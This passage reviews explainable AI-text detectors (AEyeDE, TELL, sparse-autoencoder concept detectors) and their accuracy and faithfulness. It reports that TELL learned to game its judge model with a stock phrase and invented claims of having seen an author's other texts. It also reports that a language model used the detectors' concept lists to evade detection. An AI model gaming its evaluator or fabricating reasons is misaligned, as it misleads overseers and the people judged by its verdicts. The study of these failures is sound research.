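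### Attention maps as evidence

A detector can also use a signal that people can see but not interpret. The detector in *AEyeDE* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) runs a text through a second language model and averages the attention weights of all its heads and layers into one map. A small image classifier then decides from the map whether a human or a machine wrote the text.

The attention maps contain a lot of information about authorship. When the researchers trained a separate classifier for each text generator, using attention weights from a model in the same family as the generator, F1 was between 96.3% and 99.3%. When they pooled several generators in training, F1 fell to about 75%, below the roughly 80.5% that comes from labelling every text as AI. F1 somewhat understates AEyeDE's performance here. With a false positive rate of 1% on human texts, it still caught 57% to 59%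 of AI texts, more than any detector it was compared with.

To see what the classifier had learned, Nourbakhsh and colleagues divided the maps into small patches and grouped similar ones. On HC3, one group with horizontal bands made up 20.7% of patches from machine texts and 9.7% from human texts. They then blanked out patches and measured the change in the classifier's output. Across the 15 leading groups in each experiment, the difference in a group's frequency between machine and human texts had almost no correlation on average with the effect of blanking it out (mean −0.03, standard deviation 0.36).

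The classifier therefore doesn't necessarily rely on a pattern that is more common in machine texts. Pangram's highlighted phrases have the same limitation. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments had already shown that attention weights can be useful to another model without proving that they explain a decision. In AEyeDE, the attention weights come from a different model than the one that makes the decision. Horizontal bands would also mean little to a student disputing a verdict.

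### A detector that writes out its reasons

TELL, the detector that Creo and Ranganath propose in *Show, Don't TELL*, is a large language model trained to copy out a text while marking passages that suggest a human or an AI wrote it. After each marked passage, it writes a reason and a score for the strength of the evidence. It writes the overall verdict last.

TELL had an AUROC of 0.927 and a Pangram model had 0.911, but the difference was not statistically significant. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, TELL caught 63.8% of AI texts.

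#### Does the verdict depend on the reasons?

TELL's annotations can influence the verdict that follows them, because a language model generates each word from everything before it. But TELL has the whole text as input before it writes anything, so it could reach a verdict first and then produce annotations to match.

The training gives some reason to suspect this. For most of the initial examples, GPT-5.5 received a human text and an AI-edited version, was told which was which, and wrote annotations that mostly supported that answer. TELL therefore learned from reasons written after the answer was given. Later training rewarded annotations that matched the true author and reasons that a judge model rated as credible. Neither reward required the verdict to follow from the annotations.

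TELL also learned to exploit the judge by adding the phrase "this is a very common strong AI sign" to its AI annotations, which raised their scores without adding information. In other cases, it generated claims of having seen the same author's punctuation in other texts. Creo and Ranganath changed the judge's instructions to discourage this.

The TELL paper reports no test of whether the verdict depends on the annotations. One could replace the annotations with ones that support the opposite verdict, keep the text the same, and have TELL write the verdict again. If the verdict stayed the same, it would not be based on the annotations. If it changed, it would depend on them, but TELL might still have marked each passage for a reason other than the one it wrote.

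#### Convincing reasons and checkable ones

Creo and Ranganath instead compared TELL's explanations with comments by human experts on 200 texts. Five language models ranked the explanations and comments by how convincing they were, and TELL won 72.3% of the comparisons. To keep the judges from simply preferring AI-sounding prose, the model that TELL is built on first rewrote the human comments in TELL's style. That model was also one of the five judges. The result is evidence only that language models find TELL's explanations plausible. The researchers could not afford a human evaluation.

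A convincing explanation can contain a false reason. TELL correctly classified the opening of the first Harry Potter book as human-written, but one of the reasons it gave was a missing full stop after "Dudley", where none was needed because the sentence continues.

Some of TELL's annotations are useful whether or not they are faithful. In one AI-written passage, it flagged the claim that Berlin is the capital of France. In another, it flagged that clubs of 15, 12 and 9 students can't all have different members if there are only 24 students in total. A teacher can check these mistakes without trusting the detector, but they don't prove that AI wrote the text, because students make mistakes too.

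### Turning a network's activity into named concepts

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall et al., October 2026) describes a way to rebuild a neural detector so that its verdict is a sum of named concepts.

A single number inside a neural network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It converts the numbers $x$ that a layer computes for one token into a much longer list of features $h$, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct $x$:

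$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. In its basic form, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Ideally, each remaining feature represents one recognisable thing, such as the word "thorough".

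Dugan and colleagues build their detector in four stages:

1. Train a language model, Gemma-2-2b, further to distinguish human from AI texts.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on each of four of its layers, with 16,384 features per layer.
3. Have another language model describe each feature in at most 20 words, and keep only the features with accurate descriptions.
4. Train a linear classifier on the features that remain.

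In the third stage, the language model tests a description's accuracy by using it to predict how strongly the feature responds to 50 passages. The description's score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual responses. The main experiments kept features whose descriptions scored above 0.7.

The classifier takes each feature's highest value $h_i$ anywhere in the text, multiplies it by a weight $w_i$, and adds the results to a constant $b$:

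$$\text{score} = b + \sum_i w_i h_i$$

For one human-written peer review, features pointing to AI added 0.78, features pointing to a human subtracted 1.53, and the constant was −0.51. The total of −1.26 corresponds to a 22% probability that the review was written by AI. The model adds these contributions directly to get its score, so there is no need to estimate them with SHAP. However, the display shows only the largest ones. For an AI-written review, seven listed features supplied 1.35 of the 2.22 points towards AI, and 15 unlisted features supplied the rest.

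#### What it costs in accuracy

The table gives the percentage of AI texts each detector catches when it wrongly flags 5% of human texts. The last column is for a version that uses Gemma-2-2b without training it as a detector.

| Test texts | Neural detector | Neural detector rebuilt from concepts | Concepts from the untrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLING, like the training texts | 98.9 | 96.7 | 81.4 |
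| COLING, first new set | 77.9 | 67.9 | 92.3 |
| COLING, second new set | 53.2 | 49.1 | 89.2 |
| RAID | 74.9 | 64.5 | 84.4 |

Rebuilding the neural detector lowered its performance by 2 to 10 percentage points, but its F1 changed less, falling by at most 2 points and rising by almost 4 on RAID. The version in the last column did much better on new texts, although Dugan and colleagues caution that these texts overlap in subject with the training data.

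These figures don't show whether the rebuilt detector gives the same verdict as the original on each text. An institution should therefore use the rebuilt detector rather than present its concepts as reasons for the original's verdicts.

#### Removing one concept at a time

Dugan and colleagues tested the descriptions by giving a language model the description of one feature, asking it to rewrite a text without that feature, and running the detector on the rewritten text. If the description is right, the detector's score should change by about as much as the feature had contributed.

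For the rebuilt neural detector, the rank correlation between average contribution and average change was 0.80 on peer reviews and 0.62 on general texts. The change was in the expected direction for 99.1% of features on peer reviews and 73.2% on general texts. The rewrites of general texts were less precise, changing the targeted feature by 0.63 of its typical value and other active features by an average of 0.27. About 40 features contribute to a typical verdict on a general text, so these side effects could together outweigh the intended change.

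In a second test, a language model rewrote AI texts to try to make them pass as human. Simply asking it to do so changed at most 8.7% of the detector's verdicts. With the detector's list of concepts and up to three attempts, the model changed at least 60% of verdicts for most versions of the detector, but only about 22% for a version whose evidence was spread over about 150 features. The lists evidently include much of what the verdicts depend on, and anyone who wants to evade the detector can use them as precise instructions.

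#### Concepts with the wrong name

The descriptions of a detector's features can be misleading even when the features' contributions add up exactly to its score. One version of the detector gave an AI-written answer about a newborn's blood tests an 89% probability of being AI. One feature contributed 2.10 of the total score of 2.14, and without it the probability would be about 51%. According to its description, this feature responds to filler phrases that AI models use when declining personal questions. But the answer doesn't decline anything, and the feature responded to words such as "Please note that".

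Another feature counted slightly towards a human author. Its description mentions gore and "bloodcurdling screams", but it had responded to a passage about blood transfusions. Both descriptions had accuracy scores above 0.85, so a description can score highly and still not fit a particular text. The first description is especially risky in an accusation because it calls the phrase typical of AI, and a teacher could mistake a language model's description for evidence about the student.

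Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions tend to be too broad. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the description may mention only "Tom" and still get a perfect score. About half of the descriptions they checked informally were almost exactly right, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

#### Finding and removing bad cues

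Named concepts make it easier to find dataset-specific cues. For example, on peer reviews, one of the rebuilt detector's strongest signs of GPT-4o was a double colon after a bold heading, which appeared in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 by GPT-4o. Pudasaini and colleagues note that researchers rarely use explanations to test whether a detector has learned to recognize authorship or only the style of one collection.

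If an explainable detector gives each feature a weight, a developer who considers a feature an accident of the data can set its weight to zero. This is much harder to do in an ordinary neural detector. The developer still has to decide which cues to remove. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting habit may be legitimate evidence if AI texts show it consistently across contexts.

### Do users benefit?

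ExaGPT and the sparse-autoencoder detector remove one source of error by showing users material that enters the verdict, but that doesn't mean users will judge verdicts better. Creo and Ranganath cite research showing that explanations can make people more attached to a model's answer even when it is wrong. An explanation that sums concepts exactly could have the same effect if the concepts are misnamed.

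A useful study would give teachers correct and incorrect verdicts, some with explanations and some without, and count how many incorrect ones they reject. For the sparse-autoencoder detector, it should also include explanations with deliberately wrong concept names. If teachers trusted these explanations just as much, the names would be increasing their confidence without helping them notice mistakes.
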